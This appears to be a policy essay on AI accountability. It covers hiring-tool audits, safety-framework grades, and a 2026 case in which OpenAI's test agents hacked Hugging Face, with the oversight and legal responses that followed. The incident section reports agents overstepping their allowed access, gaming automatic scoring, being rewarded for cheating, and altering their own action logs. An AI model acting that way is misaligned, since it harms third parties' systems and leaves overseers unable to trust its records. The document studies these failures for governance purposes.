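Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for published audit reports and notices. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5 per cent) and notices from 13 (3 per cent). The law covers only tools that play a large enough part in the decision, and employers judge this for themselves. An employer with no published audit may therefore have no such tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or may be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance".

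The city did little to find out which explanation was true. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied largely on complaints, but it had received only two in two years, and few job applicants can complain about a tool if nobody has told them about it.

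The published audits may also give too favorable a picture, because employers with worse results may have withheld them. The audits report an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, and nearly all the audits that Wright and colleagues found reported ratios above that level.

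A system can also pass this test and still treat a minority badly. Suppose the bank approves 680 of its 1,000 minority applicants (68 per cent) and 7,320 of the other 9,000 (81 per cent). The impact ratio is 0.84, so the bank passes. But suppose it wrongly refused 150 of the minority applicants and 50 of the others. Without these errors, it would have approved 83 per cent of minority applicants and 82 per cent of the rest.

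New York's law specified what auditors should measure and required them to be independent, but it let employers decide whether they needed an audit, and the city rarely checked. Its failure is therefore weak evidence against audits in general, but much stronger evidence that a duty to publish achieves little unless someone checks for missing reports.

### Grades for AI developers

Most of the largest AI developers publish a safety framework. In 2025 Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French research organisation, scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. Most companies did not state in numbers how much risk they would accept, or what would make them pause development.

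The criteria were demanding. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company combining the best practices from all 12 frameworks would still score only 52 per cent. This is probably both because the whole industry is far behind aviation or nuclear power and because some of the criteria do not suit a technology whose risks are so hard to quantify.

In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute graded eight companies on a wider range of safety practices. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five, including xAI and Meta, received a D or D-. The institute campaigns for stricter rules, so it has an interest in low grades, though it asked a panel of outside experts to assign the grades.

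These grades are a year old, and companies have revised their frameworks since then. Like the scores for the White House commitments, the grades are also limited because the graders mostly had to rely on what companies wrote about themselves. Whether a company follows its framework under pressure becomes visible only when something goes wrong.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test of the agents' hacking skills. OpenAI described the incident in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August with a longer technical report. The table combines this account with Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

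| Date | Event | Who noticed, and what they did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | Agents exchanged messages and reached the internet without permission | An internal OpenAI team saw some of this, but the leaders of the July response did not know how significant it was |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity | On-call staff traced it to the agents and let the test continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI's security team opened an incident after an outage | The team made repairs, and the tests resumed |
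| 11–13 July | The intrusion into Hugging Face reached its peak | OpenAI did not notice |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion | It did not know whose model was responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face | It asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert | Staff investigated and linked the intrusion to OpenAI's agents |
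| 21 July | OpenAI publicly accepted that its models were responsible | |

OpenAI's monitoring produced a warning two weeks before the intrusion peaked, but the people who received it did not stop the test. A separate team had seen related behaviour a month earlier. OpenAI would therefore find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen trouble, even if nobody predicted an attack on this particular company.

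In its technical report, OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The commentary *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* points out that a summary by the company used "should have" instead. "Could have" means only that an earlier response was possible, whereas "should have" is an admission that staff fell short of what OpenAI could reasonably expect of them.

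OpenAI also concedes that its training may have encouraged the agents. During one training run, models increasingly tried to get around the limits of their environment, and some received rewards for answers they got by cheating. OpenAI identified this trend when it reviewed its records after the break-in. If someone had been responsible for reviewing those records during training, the company might have found the trend before giving the model a hacking test.

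### Who could question OpenAI

OpenAI explained a good deal in a 37-page technical report. It also gave about 1,300 transcripts of agents' activity to two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, which published a 91-page analysis on the same day as the report. According to Forlini, METR said this set "an excellent precedent" for independent investigation.

The outside reviewers also improved the public account. In July, Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* reported OpenAI's explanation that the models had gone to "extreme lengths" to obtain the solution to a test. METR and Redwood found that the agents already knew how to produce answers when they attacked Hugging Face, and that they did so mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked so they could fool it. The agents also tried to alter the logs of their own actions. This finding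 matters well beyond OpenAI because an auditor who trusted those logs could have reached the wrong conclusion.

But OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period covers most of what the agents did to Hugging Face, but it leaves out the parts where OpenAI's staff made the important choices: the observations in May, the decision on 27 June to continue, and the response after 19 July. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how its own processes affected the response. Forlini adds that OpenAI did not publish the exact instructions it gave the agents.

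For accountability in Bovens's sense, OpenAI also had to answer to a forum. Several looked at the incident, with very different powers.

| Forum | What it could ask | What it could do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's board committee on safety | Anything | Change the company's practices, as part of the company |
| METR and Redwood Research | Questions within the period OpenAI chose | Publish their findings |
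| Hugging Face | Whatever OpenAI agreed to answer | Criticise OpenAI, end its co-operation or sue |
| State attorneys general | Anything a subpoena lawfully covers | Ask a court for penalties and orders |

OpenAI's board-level Safety and Security Committee was involved from the start. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) quotes OpenAI's promise in July that the committee would oversee the review. Hugging Face had no authority over the review. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, praised OpenAI's co-operation but on 25 July also called for "radical transparency". ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that he asked OpenAI to release the details of the hack and provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence.

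State authorities could demand answers from OpenAI. *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 4 August the attorneys general of 15 states told the company to preserve all its records of the breach. Later that month, Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, sent OpenAI a subpoena. *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Marshall wants to know whether the company's safety controls and oversight broke consumer protection law.

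California went furthest when its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November for unfair business practices and for creating a public nuisance. Bonta alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). He also alleges in the lawsuit that OpenAI refused to describe all the incidents it knew about, and answered subpoenas with "self-serving blog posts", public information and redacted messages.

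OpenAI replied that it had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem, and pointed to its technical report, the independent one, and its notices to affected organisations. It also said that the lawsuit singled it out for a challenge that every major laboratory has identified. Anthropic and Meta lent this last point some support when they disclosed, after the incident, that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. But that doesn't answer the charge that OpenAI withheld information about its own incident.

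No court has decided whether Bonta is right. If he is, OpenAI gave a full account to the reviewers it had chosen and a poor one to the forum that could punish it. Even if he is wrong, OpenAI decided what the public would learn during the first months. So its August account was substantial but voluntary disclosure, and the subpoenas and lawsuit could turn it into accountability.

The likely penalty is uncertain. California is asking for $2,500 per violation, which would total only $200,000 if a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, but courts can count violations in other ways. The state also wants an order against the practices it objects to, and that order could affect OpenAI more than a fine.

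### Criticism from departing staff

Employees can sometimes tell a forum what a company's reports leave out. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81*. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left OpenAI. He described the company's culture as "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was tightening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

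Robinson's criticism deserves attention because outsiders rely on the kind of report he used to write, but a general charge about culture is hard to check. The New York Times published more specific evidence on 29 September, based on company emails. It found that executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the models began to hack other companies, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Duball adds that the executives had pressed for faster testing. A court or regulator could ask who wrote those emails and what they knew.

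OpenAI has slowed down in one clear case. According to The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety*, the company stopped reinforcement learning on new models while it made its test environments more secure and extended its monitoring. It also delayed a model called Astra. OpenAI probably gave up a good deal by taking these steps. But it decided for itself when to pause and when it had done enough to resume, so the pause does not show that anyone else could have made it stop.

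### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report certain serious incidents to the state within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report dangers, so they may not have to resign before speaking out.

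Under SB 53, a company still writes its own rules, but it can be penalised up to $1 million for each violation of them. This partly answers the objection that self-written rules bind nobody. However, it also rewards vagueness, because a company can break a promise to stop testing within an hour of any alert but will almost never break a promise to "respond appropriately". The maximum penalty per violation is also small, at 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company that has these duties.

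The law's definition of a serious incident is narrow too. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury, and the Hugging Face break-in caused neither. Another category covers models that deceive their developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue about whether this covers agents that tampered with their logs during a test.

An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required annual outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. The final law requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, wants federal law to go further. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* quotes her complaint that "No independent auditors verify their safety claims". She would make the largest companies submit to third-party audits and give federal and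 state regulators the power to enforce and update the companies' safety frameworks.

### The White House Accord

The federal government has so far chosen voluntary commitments. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.

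Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the document, which describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, including for attempts to hack other systems. An internal team should make sure the monitoring works and somebody fixes any problems. An independent external auditor or evaluator should assess the same controls. An independent committee of the board should receive reports from all of them.

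Trump called the Accord "morally binding", and Duball notes that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Basu describes it as formalized self-regulation, though the text leaves room for future laws. Two of the signatories, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, called it "a start".

On 3 December the White House and the companies agreed on deadlines, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI. Each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a softer commitment on the last layer, that the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the same January date. Stan (2026), in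 *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The Accord would improve on current practice by bringing outsiders into companies that have so far chosen when to invite them. But each company hires its own auditor, much as the plants in Gujarat did. The auditor will assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what the controls are intended to do. Companies have until a month after they hire the auditors to settle their minimum standards. The results go to a committee of the company's own board, so the public and the government may not see them.

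It is also doubtful whether the Accord would have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI already had a board safety committee and monitoring that raised an alert in June. It seems to have lacked someone who knew about both the May observations and the June alert and could stop the test. The new internal team could fill that role if it has the authority to overrule researchers who want to continue. An external auditor might have noticed that OpenAI had nobody in that role.

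Government testing is another kind of outside scrutiny. In May 2026 the US government signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In August it talked with several companies about a framework for reviewing models before release. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) reports that there was no plan to publish the details. Officials who test a model can question its developer with more authority than a hired auditor can. But if they keep the results secret, outsiders cannot judge whether they asked the right questions.

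### Measuring whether audits work

Comparing the number of incidents before and after companies hire independent auditors could mislead, because auditors find incidents that nobody had recorded. If a company reports 20 incidents in the year before its first audit and 40 in the year after, it may have become more dangerous, or it may only be reporting a larger share of its incidents. Researchers would need a count that does not depend on the company's own diligence, such as reports from the organisations whose systems its AI agents entered.

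They would also need a comparison group. All six companies plan to hire auditors by the same date, so if incidents fall in 2027, better models or new security tools might be the reason. A regulator could learn much more from banks, because there are many of them. It could assign independent auditors to half of them at random, let the other half keep choosing their own, and require every bank to lend to a small random sample of the applicants it refused who were just below its cut-off. After two years, it could compare how many of those applicants repaid in each half.

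How soon researchers could tell whether audits reduce incidents at AI developers depends on how often the incidents happen. If California's figure of more than 80 losses of control at one company is roughly right, researchers might see within a year or two whether such events become rarer. Break-ins as serious as the one at Hugging Face would take much longer to assess. If the six companies would otherwise have two a year between them and audits halved that number, after ten years researchers would be comparing about ten incidents with an expected 20, a difference that might still be due to chance. Researchers could not wait for incident counts to judge whether audits prevent a catastrophe.

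Testing the auditors directly would be quicker. Several developers have records of incidents they have investigated but not published in full. A company could give an auditor the records from the weeks before such an incident, without revealing what happened next, and see whether the auditor recommends stopping the test. If auditors chosen by the company miss warnings that randomly assigned ones catch, the Accord's method of hiring them needs to change.

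Most governments do not yet collect the data needed to tell whether audits have reduced harm. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August and found that fewer than 30 per cent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. In the other countries, a regulator would have to ask the companies whether audits had reduced harm.
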